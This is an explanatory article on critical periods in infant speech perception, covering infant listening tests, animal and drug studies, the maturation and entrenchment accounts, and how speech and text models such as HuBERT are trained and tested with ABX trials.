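# Critical periods in speech perception and how much language artificial models need

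## Speech sounds, infant listening tests and models that learn from data

Speech perception is how a listener turns a stream of sound into the consonants, vowels and words of a language. Infants begin learning to do this long before they can talk, and within about a year they have become worse at telling apart many foreign speech sounds and better at telling apart many sounds of their own language. Many researchers think this happens in a critical period, a limited stretch of development when a certain kind of input has a strong and lasting effect that it does not have earlier or later. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, also learn language from exposure, so it is natural to compare them with infants.

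Children hear far less language than large language models are trained on. *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (Räsänen, 2026) describes a simulation that assumes a child has heard 3,200 hours of speech by the age of three, or roughly a thousand hours a year. Even at three words a second without pauses, a thousand hours would contain only about eleven million words. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the larger of two new models on 33 trillion tokens, each a word or a piece of one. How much exposure a learner needs could be a separate question from whether it must come early. A learner might need very little input but only at the right age, or a great deal of it at any age.

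### Phonemes and contrasts

A phoneme is a unit of sound that distinguishes words in a language. *Bit* and *bat* differ only in their vowels, so those vowels are separate phonemes in English. Most languages have a few dozen phonemes.

A phonetic contrast is a difference between two speech sounds, such as English r and l. It is native for listeners whose language uses it to tell words apart and non-native for other listeners. English speakers use r and l to distinguish *rock* from *lock*, but no two Japanese words differ in that way, so the contrast is non-native for Japanese listeners. Hindi has two t sounds where English has one. The tip of the tongue touches the upper teeth for the dental t and curls back towards the roof of the mouth for the retroflex t. *Motī* with a dental t means "pearl", and *moṭī* with a retroflex t means "fat". This contrast is non-native for English speakers because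 English does not use it to tell words apart.

Nothing in the sound wave marks a contrast as native. To explain what a phonetic category is, Werker and Gervain point out in *Speech Perception in Infancy* that two recordings of p can differ physically as much as a p differs from a b. However, only the difference between p and b changes a word.

A phoneme rarely sounds the same twice. *Bigger is not Always Better* (2023), a study of speech models, notes that a phoneme's immediate neighbours can drastically alter its mix of frequencies. In *key* and *coo*, for example, the lips and tongue prepare for the vowel during the k, so the two k's sound different. Vowels also differ between speakers, such as a child's mother and father. Räsänen adds that the mother's own speech changes when she is tired, excited, in a hurry or talking to the child, and that echo and household noise add further variation.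 The learner therefore has to ignore some very large differences in sound while attending to some small ones, and which small ones matter depends on the language. Speakers also don't leave gaps between phonemes to show where one stops.

### Testing a listener who cannot answer

A six-month-old can't press a button to report whether two sounds are the same or different, as an adult in a listening experiment can, so researchers have to infer the answer from something the infant does anyway or can quickly learn to do.

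In the conditioned head turn procedure, the experimenter teaches an infant to turn towards a visual reward when a sound changes. *Perceptual Improvement of Lexical Tones in Infants*, a study of the pitch patterns that distinguish words in Mandarin, used a typical version. A loudspeaker repeated one syllable every two seconds while an assistant kept the infant busy with toys. At some point the syllable changed, and during training the change came with the reward, which in such studies is usually a toy that lights up. After training, an infant who turns when the syllable changes, but not when it stays the same, has heard the difference.

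The method yields an answer on every trial, so a researcher can score an individual child. A failure is harder to interpret, because the infant may not hear the difference, may not understand the task, or may be more interested in the assistant's toys. *Relationship between Behavioral Infant Speech Perception and Hearing Age* points out that infants do better when they come back for repeated sessions, so a poor first score partly reflects inexperience with the task. The procedure also works only from about six months, and past studies lost between 5 and 50 percent of their infants to fussiness, ear trouble or failure to complete the training, so the published scores leave those infants out.

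Habituation procedures rely on infants getting bored with a repeated sound. In *The perception of speech modulation cues in lexical tones*, which tested babies in Paris and Taipei, each infant sat on a caregiver's lap in front of a checkerboard on a screen. A sound played while the infant looked at the checkerboard and stopped when the infant looked away for two seconds or the recording ended. An observer who did not know which sound was playing timed the looks, and the caregiver listened to masking music to avoid giving the infant cues. Infants look for less time as a sound repeats. When looking times have fallen enough, the experimenter switches to a new sound, and if looking recovers, the infants noticed the switch.

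If every /la/ in a listening test is the same recording, an infant may react to a quirk of that recording rather than to the consonant. *An exploratory fNIRS study on directional asymmetry in segmental discrimination* tested Japanese infants of five and nine months on /la/ and /ra/, and guarded against this by drawing the fifteen syllables of each trial from a pool of ten recordings.

Looking times are noisy, and each infant provides only a few after the switch, so habituation mostly supports conclusions about groups, not individual infants. A null result is again ambiguous, because an infant may hear a change but not be interested in it. Small differences in procedure can also change the result. *Perceptual Reorganization of Lexical Tones* compared habituation with familiarization, in which the first sound plays for a fixed time (here 30 seconds) whether or not the infant has lost interest.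 Six-month-olds gave different results under the two procedures, and habituation produced the larger group effects. The paper also notes that most studies reporting that infants can discriminate tones used habituation, while most that reported a decline used familiarization. The procedure therefore matters when interpreting a report that infants have lost a contrast.

Infants younger than about six months show little behaviour that researchers can use, so researchers measure brain activity instead. *Fast phonetic learning occurs already in 2-to-3-month old infants* measured the mismatch response. Electrodes on the scalp record electrical activity while the infant hears one sound many times, such as the vowel of *bet*, and occasionally a different one, such as the vowel of *bat*. The researchers average the activity that follows each sound and subtract one average from the other. If the two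 averages differ reliably, the auditory system has registered the change. The infant does not need to pay attention and can even be asleep.

Measuring a mismatch response doesn't require the infant to do anything, which is a great advantage with two-month-olds but also limits what the method can show. A mismatch response is evidence that the brain detected a difference between two sounds. It does not establish that the infant could act on the difference, or that the brain sorts the sounds into separate phonemes. An infant could therefore show a mismatch response to a pair of sounds and still fail the head turn test on the same pair.

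### How a text model learns

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. Common words stay whole, rarer words are split into pieces, and punctuation marks become separate tokens, so token counts are higher than word counts. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), 24 million words of transcribed talk with children came to about 47 million tokens, though the ratio varies with the text and the tokenizer.

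Training consists of repeated next-token prediction. The network receives a stretch of text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The correct answer is the token that actually follows in the text. Suppose the text is *the baby drank her milk*, and after *her* the network gives *milk* a probability of 0.05. The penalty, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, about 3.0. The training program calculates how a slight change in each of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, would change the loss, then shifts each one slightly in the direction that lowers it. If *milk* later gets a probability of 0.5 in the same place, the loss there is about 0.7.

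Nobody labels the nouns or explains the grammar. If the finished network reflects grammatical rules, it does so because they help with prediction. Companies usually train the network further to make it an assistant, but the trillions of tokens are used in this first stage.

Any comparison with children needs to distinguish the total amount of text a model has processed from the amount of different text it has had, because a model can go through the same text many times. In the 2026 study of word learning, the models made 20 passes over their training text.

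### How a speech model learns

A self-supervised speech model is a neural network that learns from raw audio, without transcripts, by predicting hidden or future parts of it. As described above, the network makes a prediction, compares it with what was actually there, and adjusts its parameters. The main difficulty is choosing what it should predict, because audio is not already divided into tokens. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) list three obstacles in *HuBERT*: an utterance contains many sounds, no inventory of those sounds exists in advance, and the network is not given the boundaries between them.

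HuBERT, the model they built, gets round this with a rough inventory that improves as training goes on.

1. A standard clustering program sorts short slices of audio, called frames, into 100 groups by acoustic similarity. Each frame now has a group number, which serves as a crude label.
2. The training program blanks out stretches of the recording. It picks 8 percent of the frames at random as starting points and hides ten frames from each, which is a fifth of a second.
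3. The network predicts the group numbers of the hidden frames from the audio on either side.
4. After many rounds of this, the clustering program sorts the frames again, now into 500 groups. This time it uses the network's own internal description of each frame (a long list of numbers, or vector), and a new round of training begins with the better labels.

Hsu and colleagues argue that the poor quality of the early labels does less harm than one might expect. The network can learn which sounds tend to follow which as long as the clustering program labels similar sounds consistently.

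*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced contrastive predictive coding, in which a network learns to predict later audio from earlier audio. One part of the network turns the audio into a vector every 10 milliseconds. Another part condenses the vectors so far into a summary, and the network uses that summary to predict the vectors to come, up to 12 steps (120 milliseconds) ahead in the speech experiments. Neighbouring instants of sound are nearly alike, so predicting the very next vector takes little knowledge of speech. Predicting a tenth of a second ahead takes more, because the speaker may have moved on to another phoneme by then.

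Predicting vectors and not the sound wave itself allows the network to drop detail such as hiss. It also opens a loophole. If the network gave every sound the same vector, every prediction would come out right and the network would have learned nothing. The word "contrastive" refers to the remedy. The network has to pick the true future vector out of a line-up that includes vectors from other moments. For each candidate it computes a score for how well that candidate fits the past, and the loss is

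loss = −log (score of the true future ÷ sum of the scores of all candidates).

A network that gave every sound the same vector would score the true future and the nine distractors equally. It would therefore give the true future a probability of one in ten, for a loss of about 2.3. A network can do better only by giving different vectors to different stretches of speech. Contrastive predictive coding uses only past audio, as a listener must in real time, whereas HuBERT uses the audio on both sides of the masked stretch.

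### The ABX test

Researchers examine a model's internal vectors to find out whether it separates r from l, because neither kind of training teaches it to name phonemes. They usually use the ABX test, in which A and B are two short stretches of speech that differ in one sound. *Learning weakly supervised multimodal phoneme embeddings* (2017) uses *beg* and *bag* as its example, though the stretches need not be words. X is another recording of the same sequence as A. The model passes the trial if its vectors for X are closer to those for A than to those for B.

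Two recordings of a word rarely have the same length, so dynamic time warping lines them up, matching a long vowel in one with a short vowel in the other, and adds up the distances between the matched frames. *fastabx* (Poli, Chemla and Dupoux, 2025) gives the scoring rule. A trial counts 1 if the distance d(A,X) is smaller than d(B,X), one half if they are equal, and 0 otherwise. The ABX score is the average over all trials, and chance is 50 percent. Many papers instead report the error rate, which is 100 percent minus the score, so zero is perfect.

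In an example trial with made-up distances, A is a woman saying *rock*, B is the same woman saying *lock*, and X is a man saying *rock*. If the distance from A to X is 0.31 and the distance from B to X is 0.44, X is nearer to A and the model passes. The change of voice adds to both distances, so ideally the consonant decides the trial. In a second trial, with other speakers, the distances are 0.52 and 0.47. X is now nearer to B, the wrong word, so the model fails. If the model passes a third trial and a fourth is a tie, its score over the four is (1 + 0 + 1 + 0.5) ÷ 4, or 62.5 percent.

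*Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) applied the test to HuBERT in this form, with X always in a different voice from A and B. It also recorded the size of the margin, which is the distance to the other sound minus the distance to the matching one. The margin is 0.13 for the first trial above and −0.05 for the second. Poli and colleagues also allow an easier version with one speaker for all three recordings. Scores from the two versions are not interchangeable.

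Researchers can give the same r and l trials to a model trained on Japanese and one trained on English, much as a laboratory tests Japanese and American babies on the same syllables, but the parallel has limits. Babies get bored or fussy, while a model can go through thousands of trials. A good ABX score shows only that the distinction is present in the model's vectors, so it is closer to a mismatch response than to a head turn. Räsänen notes that a model's score for a foreign language may average over all the contrasts in that language, while most infant experiments on foreign sounds have used a few contrasts that researchers picked because the infant's own language lacks them.

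## What a critical period is and what opens and closes it

A critical period begins at the age when some kind of input starts to have a strong effect on development (the onset) and ends at the age when that effect stops (the offset). Anyone who claims to have found one must also specify the input and the lasting change it produces. For speech sounds, the input is the speech an infant hears, and the lasting change is that the listener distinguishes native contrasts easily and many non-native ones poorly. Zhao and Kuhl (2017), in *Effects of enriched auditory experience on infants' speech perception*, place this period between about six and twelve months of age, though they call it "sensitive" rather than "critical".

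White, Hutka and colleagues (2013), in *Learning, neural plasticity and sensitive periods*, distinguish critical periods from sensitive periods. A critical period is short and sharply bounded, and its effects are irreversible. In a sensitive period, the effect of input rises and falls gradually, and learning remains possible afterwards. An adult's success in learning a non-native contrast would count against a critical period for that contrast, but would be compatible with a sensitive period as long as adults learn less than infants from the same input. White and colleagues note that many researchers use the terms interchangeably. Janet Werker and Richard Tees, the psychologists whose 1984 experiments showed that infants lose the ability to distinguish some foreign consonants within their first year, later suggested the term "optimal period" for speech, which doesn't imply that the period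 has sharp edges or that learning ends.

Perceptual narrowing is the observed change by which infants get worse at distinguishing many non-native contrasts and better at distinguishing many native ones. Observing this change doesn't explain it, and it could happen without a critical period. If a child moved to a new country at ten and within a year heard the local contrasts as well as the local children did, the narrowing in that child's infancy would have been a reversible adjustment to the surrounding speech. In *Perceptual Narrowing During Infancy*, Maurer and Werker summarise the evidence that perception narrows, for faces as well as languages, and then ask separately whether learning or processes internal to the infant control the timing.

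Differences in practice can also look like the effect of a critical period. A violinist who started at five will usually play better at twenty-five than one who started at fifteen, but has had twice as many years of practice. To isolate the effect of starting age, a researcher has to compare people who began at different ages but have had the same amount of practice.

Whether a critical period has closed also depends on the kind of learning. White and colleagues describe an experiment in which two groups of adult rats heard the same sounds, which varied in frequency and intensity. One group had to respond to frequency and the other to intensity, and each group's auditory cortex changed only for the feature that mattered to its task. The adult brains were still plastic, but exposure alone did not change them as it does in young animals. Adults may therefore be able to learn a speech contrast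 through weeks of drills even if there is a critical period for learning it just by listening.

### Kittens and sparrows

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of a kitten for a time and then recorded from single cells in its visual cortex. Most of these cells normally respond to both eyes, but after the closure nearly all of them responded only to the eye that had stayed open. This fits the definition of a critical period well. Kittens are susceptible from around the fourth week after birth until around the end of the third month, the relevant input is normal vision through both eyes, and the change is lasting. At the most sensitive age, three or four days of closure alter the cortex, while months of closure have no such effect on an adult cat.

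Rats show a similar effect in hearing. White and colleagues describe an experiment in which nine-day-old pups and adult rats heard pulses of white noise for 20 days. When the pups were 80 days old, about seven weeks after the noise stopped, cells in their auditory cortex still responded to an unusually broad range of frequencies, and the cortex distinguished little more than high sounds from low ones. The adults' auditory cortex showed no significant change.

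Birdsong is closer to language because a young bird has to learn it from others. Peter Marler played recordings of song to white-crowned sparrows he had raised away from adults. Birds that heard the recordings between about 10 and 50 days after hatching sang a version of that song months later. Birds that heard them only after that age sang abnormal songs, much like birds that had never heard any song. This apparent offset at 50 days held for recordings but not for live birds. In the 1980s, Luis Baptista and Lewis Petrinovich put young sparrows older than 50 days next to live adult singers, and many of them learned the adults' songs. A description of when a critical period closes should therefore include the kind of input the learner received.

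None of these animal experiments shows how much input the learner needs. A sparrow with a forty-day window might need to hear its song twenty times or twenty thousand times, and an experimenter would have to vary the number of songs it hears within the window to find out. The length of the window sets only an upper limit, since an animal that learns within it cannot have used more input than it heard there. At roughly a thousand hours of speech a year, an infant would hear about five hundred hours in the six months that Zhao and Kuhl give for speech sounds, and might need nearly all of that or a small fraction of it.

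### Lenneberg's proposal for language

Eric Lenneberg, a linguist and psychologist, made the best-known case for a critical period in human language in *Biological Foundations of Language* (1967). He argued that children can acquire a first language from mere exposure only between about age two and puberty. In his view, the brain is too immature before age two, and by puberty its left and right hemispheres have specialized for different functions and it has lost the flexibility that language learning requires.

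Nobody can raise a child without language as an experiment, so Lenneberg relied on cases of illness and injury. Children who lost language after left-hemisphere damage often recovered it, apparently because the right hemisphere took over, but adults with similar damage often did not recover. Children who went deaf after hearing some speech did better in later language training than children born deaf. Lenneberg also noted that adults who learn a foreign language usually keep an accent.

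Later findings have cast doubt on his dates. Researchers argued that the hemispheres specialise long before puberty, and infants begin tuning in to speech sounds more than a year before his proposed onset. He also gave a single window for all of language, but White and colleagues note that people go on learning words throughout life, while sounds and grammar seem to depend more on the age at which learning starts. Age can also affect sounds and grammar differently. In a study they describe of native Korean speakers who had moved to the United States between the ages of 1 and 23, those who arrived older had stronger accents, even after the researchers allowed for schooling, length of residence and use of each language. The link between age of arrival and judgements of English grammar disappeared after the same adjustment. Evidence for a window in one part of language is therefore weak evidence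 for a window in another.

### The biological model

Lenneberg could describe the loss of flexibility only in general terms. Werker and Hensch (2015), in *Critical Periods in Speech Perception*, apply a more detailed account to speech. In their model, the balance between excitation and inhibition in the brain opens the critical period, and "molecular brakes" close it. Excitatory neurons make the neurons they connect to more likely to fire, and inhibitory neurons make them less likely to. Most of the evidence comes from the visual cortex of rodents, where the sequence is roughly as follows.

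1. Early in life, excitatory connections already work but inhibition is weak. Signals from the eyes or ears arrive amid a lot of background firing, so a cell has little means of picking out the inputs that reliably arrive together.
2. A class of inhibitory neurons then matures. Researchers identify them by a protein they contain, parvalbumin. These cells fire very fast and suppress activity that is badly timed, and the window opens once inhibition is strong enough.
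3. Inputs now compete. Connections that are active at the same time as the receiving cell grow stronger, and the others weaken. In a kitten with one eye shut, the open eye wins.
4. The brakes build up. Perineuronal nets, which are meshes of protein and sugar chains, form around the parvalbumin cells and hold their connections in place. Myelin, the fatty insulation on nerve fibres, carries signals that block new growth. Certain enzymes also keep DNA tightly packed, so that cells have less access to the genes they would need for rewiring.

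Researchers have changed when critical periods start and end in animals. Mice that cannot make enough of the main inhibitory transmitter do not enter the critical period for vision unless they receive diazepam, a sedative that strengthens inhibition. The drug works even in adulthood. In adult rats, an enzyme that dissolves perineuronal nets makes the visual cortex respond again to the closing of an eye. Strengthening inhibition does not restore plasticity in normal adults that have already passed through the critical period, so its start and end depend on different mechanisms.

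The timing of critical periods depends on brain region and experience as well as age. Parvalbumin cells mature at different rates in different parts of the brain, so there may be a series of windows, with earlier ones preparing the brain for later ones. In animals raised in complete darkness, these cells mature late and the window for vision stays open past its usual end.

Werker and Hensch conclude that the debate has moved from whether critical periods exist to what opens, closes and reopens them. This fairly describes research on the visual cortex of mice, but it assumes a good deal about human speech. Researchers can't examine perineuronal nets in living infants, so they have to test humans indirectly. They look for something that should shift the critical period, such as a drug or an early birth, and check whether perceptual narrowing shifts with it.

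### Antidepressants before birth

Serotonin reuptake inhibitors are antidepressants that raise the level of serotonin, a chemical messenger that influences how the brain develops. They cross the placenta, and in animals drugs of this kind can shift the timing of critical periods. *Prenatal exposure to antidepressants and depressed maternal mood* (Weikum et al., 2012) compared infants whose mothers had taken these drugs for depression during pregnancy, infants whose mothers had been depressed but had not taken them, and a control group whose mothers had had little or no depression. At six and ten months, the infants were tested on whether they could distinguish non-native speech sounds and whether they could distinguish languages by watching silent videos of people talking.

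The control infants' perception narrowed on the usual schedule, so they succeeded at six months and failed at ten. Infants whose mothers had taken the drugs failed at both ages, as they would if their window had closed before six months. Infants whose mothers were depressed but had taken no drugs failed at six months and succeeded at ten. Weikum and colleagues conclude that the drugs make the milestones come earlier and that depression itself delays them.

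Failure at both ages is ambiguous, because infants who were simply bad at the task would also fail at both. In a test at 36 weeks of pregnancy, control fetuses responded to a change of vowel but not to a change of consonant, while fetuses exposed to the drugs responded to both, which suggests faster development. The effect on a child's later language is uncertain. Tim Oberlander, one of the researchers, cautioned that the larger consequences were still unclear, according to the International Business Times. The result for untreated depression is harder to fit into the model. Infants normally start out able to hear non-native contrasts, so a simple delay should produce success at both six and ten months. The failure at six months needs further explanation.

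The mothers also chose their treatment with their doctors, so the groups may have differed in the severity of their depression or in other ways. Schaadt, Zsido and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Postpartum Maternal Mood With Infant Speech Perception*, later found that when mothers' mood was lower two months after the birth, their infants' brain responses to the pitch of syllables changed less between 2 and 6.5 months. This offers only loose support for the earlier link between mothers' mood and slower change, because the study concerned mood after birth and did not test the drugs.

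### Infants born early

Premature birth separates the age of the brain from the time spent listening, which normally increase together. At its first birthday, a baby born ten weeks early has heard a full year of speech through the air, but its brain is only as old, counting from conception, as that of a full-term baby of less than ten months. Researchers call a preterm infant's age counted from the due date its corrected age. If narrowing follows a biological clock, the preterm baby should stop distinguishing non-native contrasts about ten weeks later after birth than a full-term baby does. If narrowing depends on listening, both should stop at the same age after birth.

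Peña, Werker and Dehaene-Lambertz (2012), in *Earlier Speech Exposure Does Not Accelerate Speech Acquisition*, measured infants' mismatch responses to changes in speech sounds. In full-term infants, the response to a non-native change declined between 9 and 12 months. In preterm infants, the decline followed the brain's age rather than how long they had been hearing speech, as a maturational clock predicts.

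*Atypical perceptual narrowing in prematurely born infants* (Jansson-Verkasalo, Ruusuvirta and colleagues, 2010) compared 11 Finnish infants born very early, at 29 weeks on average, with 13 born at term. Both groups were tested at corrected ages of 6 and 12 months, counted from the due date. The infants heard the Finnish vowel /e/ repeatedly, with an occasional Finnish /ö/ or Estonian /õ/, a vowel that Finnish lacks. At 6 months the groups responded alike to the Estonian vowel. At 12 months the preterm infants still responded to it but the full-term infants did not, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.029). The preterm infants' perception had narrowed less even though their brains were the same age and they had heard more speech, so a maturational timetable alone cannot explain the difference.

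The samples were small, and the decline within the full-term group was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.082). Jansson-Verkasalo and colleagues acknowledge that prematurity may also affect hearing or brain development more generally. If so, the preterm infants' continued response to the foreign vowel would be weak evidence for a biological clock.

*The effects of prematurity and socioeconomic deprivation on early speech perception* (Gonzalez-Gomez, O'Brien and Harris, 2020), a larger study, gave a third answer, finding a delay in preterm infants for tones but not for consonants. It followed 38 preterm and 38 full-term infants in English-speaking families, testing each at 7.5, 9, 10.5 and 12 months after birth on the Hindi dental and retroflex t and on two Cantonese tones. The measure was how long the infants looked at a screen while the sounds played. Both groups stopped distinguishing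 the Hindi consonants at the same age after birth. The preterm infants were born more than ten weeks early on average, so if age since conception set the timing, tests about six weeks apart should have detected the delay. Full-term infants stopped distinguishing the tones by 10.5 months, and preterm infants by 12 months.

Gonzalez-Gomez and colleagues suggest that the womb may explain why preterm babies are delayed in learning tones but not consonants. The womb muffles the high frequencies that identify consonants but lets through the melody of speech and much of the vowels. All babies would then start learning consonants at birth, but preterm babies would be delayed with tones because they missed weeks of hearing pitch. Alternatively, the researchers say, an immature brain may slow the learning of pitch in particular.

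Differences between richer and poorer families are further evidence that the timing is not purely biological. Infants from better-off families had lost the ability to hear the Hindi contrast by 10.5 months, and infants from poorer families only by 12 months. The amount or kind of speech they heard could explain this difference, but the study did not measure it.

These results conflict, and a later study, *Probing the Impact of Prematurity on Segmentation Abilities*, calls the findings on preterm infants' consonants and vowels mixed. The methods may explain part of the conflict, since preterm infants might keep the mismatch response that Peña and colleagues measured while no longer showing a difference in looking time. As far as these studies show, nobody has run both tests on the same preterm infants with the same contrast. The evidence so far supports some limit on how much extra listening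 can speed up narrowing, but it doesn't show that narrowing happens at a fixed age counted from conception.

### Valproate and adult pitch learning

If brakes close a critical period, removing one should reopen it. Gervain, Vines and colleagues (2013), in *Valproate reopens critical-period learning of absolute pitch*, tested this with valproate, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder. Valproate blocks histone deacetylase, one of the enzymes that keep DNA tightly packed, and doing so had restored some early forms of learning in adult mice. Absolute pitch is the ability to name a musical note without a reference note. About one person in ten thousand has it, and nearly all of them began musical training as young children.

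The volunteers were 24 young men with little or no musical training. They took either valproate or a placebo for two weeks, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which. In the second week they spent about ten minutes a day watching a training video that paired six notes with six first names, such as "Sarah" and "David". On the last day they heard 18 piano tones and picked the name for each. Guessing would give 3 correct answers on average. The 11 men on valproate with usable data averaged 5.09, and the 12 on placebo averaged 3.50, which was not reliably better than guessing. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.02).

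That is a gain of about one and a half correct answers out of 18. The valproate group scored 28 percent, while Gervain and colleagues give a range of 70 to 99 percent for people with absolute pitch and 10 to 40 percent for everyone else. After a break, 18 of the men swapped treatments and learned new notes with new names. This time the valproate group averaged 2.75 correct answers and the placebo group 3.33, both at chance. Gervain and colleagues suspect that the names from the first round interfered with the second, as they had expected might happen. Still, the evidence for the effect comes from one comparison between two small groups.

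The blinding was also imperfect, since 17 of the 18 men who finished both rounds correctly guessed when they had taken valproate, mostly because of side effects such as drowsiness and nausea. The men did not know what the researchers hoped to find, which reduces the risk of bias. There are no scores from before training, because the men learned the pairs of notes and names during it, so the valproate group may have started with better pitch perception. Gervain and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and ask for replications.

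Adults may not need a drug to learn absolute pitch. *Absolute pitch can be learned by some adults* (2019) and *Learning fast and accurate absolute pitch judgment in adulthood* (Wong, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) both report adults who learned it through training. The 2019 paper also points out that the learning in the valproate experiment fell well short of real absolute pitch. If intensive practice alone can produce absolute pitch in adults, its window looks more like a sensitive period than a critical one, which makes absolute pitch a weaker test of whether a drug can reopen a closed window. None of these experiments tested speech sounds.

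### Maturation or entrenchment

The maturational account, which the biological model suggests, holds that age closes the critical period. Plasticity falls on a biological timetable, so a late learner's brain is less able to change, whatever they have learned before. The entrenchment account holds that learning itself reduces later change, because later knowledge builds on what the learner acquired first.

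White and colleagues suggest a version of the entrenchment account, in which the sensitive period for speech sounds may end once the brain's categories for them become specific and stable enough. Zhao and Kuhl call a similar idea "neural commitment." Japanese listeners show how this might work. Japanese has one r-like consonant where English has r and l, so a Japanese adult who hears an English r and then an English l may take both as examples of that one consonant. Each example then strengthens the single category, so more exposure makes the contrast harder to learn, while an infant who hasn't formed that category can still form two.

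Both accounts predict that adults will do worse than infants with a second language, because adults are older and already have a first language. Their predictions differ for someone who reaches adolescence without any language. On the maturational account, that person should do as badly as any other late learner, or worse. On the entrenchment account, they should do better than someone learning a second language at the same age, because no earlier language interferes.

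Deaf people who first met sign language late come close to this case. In the 1990s the psychologist Rachel Mayberry compared deaf adults who had first learned American Sign Language in late childhood or adolescence. Those who had learned English before losing their hearing did better on tests of memory for signed sentences than those who had had almost no earlier language. This counts against a simple entrenchment account, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of speech sounds. Mayberry didn't test those, and years without language may themselves do harm. An early language may also teach much that helps with a later one, such as the idea that words combine into sentences, even while its vowels and consonants interfere with learning new ones.

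Evidence from animals deprived of input seems to support entrenchment, the view that earlier learning blocks later learning. Rats raised in continuous noise, which masks the patterns in other sounds, stay in the critical period for hearing past its normal end, much as animals raised in the dark do for vision. An entrenchment theorist can say that these animals have learned nothing that would block later learning. A maturational theorist can answer that inhibitory cells need input to mature, so depriving animals of it slows maturation itself. Gervain and colleagues take a position between the two, in which critical periods close when maturation and experience together produce the changes that act as brakes on plasticity.

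Researchers can also separate the accounts by studying international adoptees, who often stop hearing their first language altogether, and artificial neural networks, which have no biological timetable unless someone builds one in. If learning one language first is enough to make a network worse at learning another, then entrenchment alone can produce such a loss, though it might still not be the cause in children.

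## How infants' hearing of speech sounds changes in the first year

By the early 1980s, Janet Werker and Richard Tees knew that English-learning infants of six to eight months could distinguish the Hindi dental t from the retroflex t as well as Hindi-speaking adults could. English-speaking adults mostly could not, and English-speaking four-year-olds did just as badly, so the ability declined sometime between eight months and four years. *Cross-language speech perception* (Werker and Tees, 1984) found that most of the decline happens before the first birthday.

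They first checked whether the result was specific to Hindi. Thompson, a Salish language of British Columbia, has two k-like consonants. The back of the tongue touches the soft palate for one and the uvula, slightly further back, for the other. English speakers usually hear both as k. All five Thompson-speaking adults passed a test of telling the two apart, as did eight of ten English-learning infants aged six to eight months. Only three of ten English-speaking adults passed.

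Werker and Tees then used the head turn procedure to test older infants from English-speaking homes on both contrasts. To pass, an infant had to respond correctly to eight out of ten sound changes, within a maximum of 25 changes. A failure counted only if the infant passed on the English syllables *ba* and *da* immediately before and after, so boredom or a wet nappy was unlikely to explain it.

| Age | Passed on the Hindi contrast | Passed on the Salish contrast |
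|---|---|---|
| 6–8 months | 11 of 12 (92%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| 8–10 months | 8 of 12 (67%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| 10–12 months | 2 of 10 (20%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |

To test whether one-year-olds are simply worse at difficult listening tasks, Werker and Tees looked for infants of 11 to 12 months who were growing up with Hindi or Thompson. They found five. Three learned the procedure, and all three quickly passed the test on the contrast from their own language. The sample is very small, but most English-learning infants of that age could not hear these contrasts.

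A bigger worry was that only about 60 percent of the 10- to 12-month-olds completed the test, compared with 85 percent of the younger infants, partly because the older ones tried to go to the toy animal instead of turning to look at it. Those who finished might have been unusual. Werker and Tees therefore followed six particularly cooperative infants through all three ages, so that drop-out couldn't explain any change. At six to eight months, all six passed on both contrasts. At eight to ten months, all six passed on the Hindi contrast and three on the Salish one. At 10 to 12 months, none passed on either, although they still passed on *ba* and *da*.

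Scoring infants against a pass mark makes the decline look more complete than it is, because an infant who notices six changes out of ten fails just like one who notices none. Kuhl, Conboy and colleagues (2008), in *Phonetic learning as a pathway to language*, review later experiments with finer measures, in which infants become worse at discriminating non-native contrasts but still perform above chance at the end of the first year.

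### Native sounds get easier

The 1984 results fitted a theory in which infants are born able to hear every contrast, and experience need only preserve the ones their language uses. For *Infants show a facilitation effect for native language phonetic perception* (2006), the psychologist Patricia Kuhl and her colleagues tested infants in the United States and Japan on the English r and l. At six to eight months, both groups scored about 64 percent in a head turn test where chance was 50 percent. At 10 to 12 months, the American infants scored about 74 percent and the Japanese infants about 60 percent. About two-thirds of the gap therefore came from the American infants getting better, and the rest from the Japanese infants getting worse.

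American infants also get worse at hearing foreign contrasts. Kuhl points out in *Is speech learning 'gated' by social brain* that their perception of a Spanish contrast and a Mandarin one declines over the same months.

Experience affects the perception of vowels even earlier. In *Linguistic experience alters phonetic perception in infants by 6 months of age* (1992), Kuhl and her colleagues tested six-month-olds in the United States and Sweden on the English vowel of *sheep* and a Swedish vowel that English lacks, which is made like the vowel of *sheep* but with rounded lips. Each infant heard a very typical example of the vowel repeatedly, then slightly altered versions of it. American infants treated about 67 percent of the altered English vowels as the same as the typical one, but only about 51 percent of the altered Swedish vowels. Swedish infants did so for about 66 percent of the altered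 Swedish vowels and 56 percent of the altered English ones.

The infants had become less sensitive to small differences that never turn one word into another, those *within* a vowel of their own language. This change differs from the one Werker and Tees found. It shows that six months of listening is enough to affect perception, at an age when infants know hardly any words.

### A timetable, and how firm it is

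According to Liu and Kager, infants' perception becomes tuned to their native language at 6 to 8 months for vowels, 6 to 9 months for lexical tones (the pitch patterns that distinguish words in languages such as Mandarin), and 8 to 12 months for consonants.

| Sounds | Usual age of tuning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vowels | 6–8 months | English-learning infants get worse at two German vowel contrasts |
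| Lexical tones | 6–9 months | English-learning infants get worse at tones, Chinese-learning infants do not |
| Consonants | 8–12 months | English-learning infants get worse at the Hindi and Salish contrasts |

The German example comes from *Developmental changes in cross-language vowel perception* (Polka and Werker, 1993). The tone example comes from a 2006 experiment that Polka, Rvachew and Mattock describe in *Experiential Influences on Speech Perception and Speech Production in Infancy*. Between six and nine months, the English-learning infants in that experiment got worse at hearing tones but stayed just as good at hearing the same pitch movements in sounds that were not speech. The decline therefore came from a change in how they treated pitch in speech, not from worse hearing.

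Vowels may come first because infants can start learning them in the womb. But the ages in the table are rough. In a study by Gonzalez-Gomez and colleagues, for example, full-term infants did not stop distinguishing two Cantonese tones until between 9 and 10.5 months.

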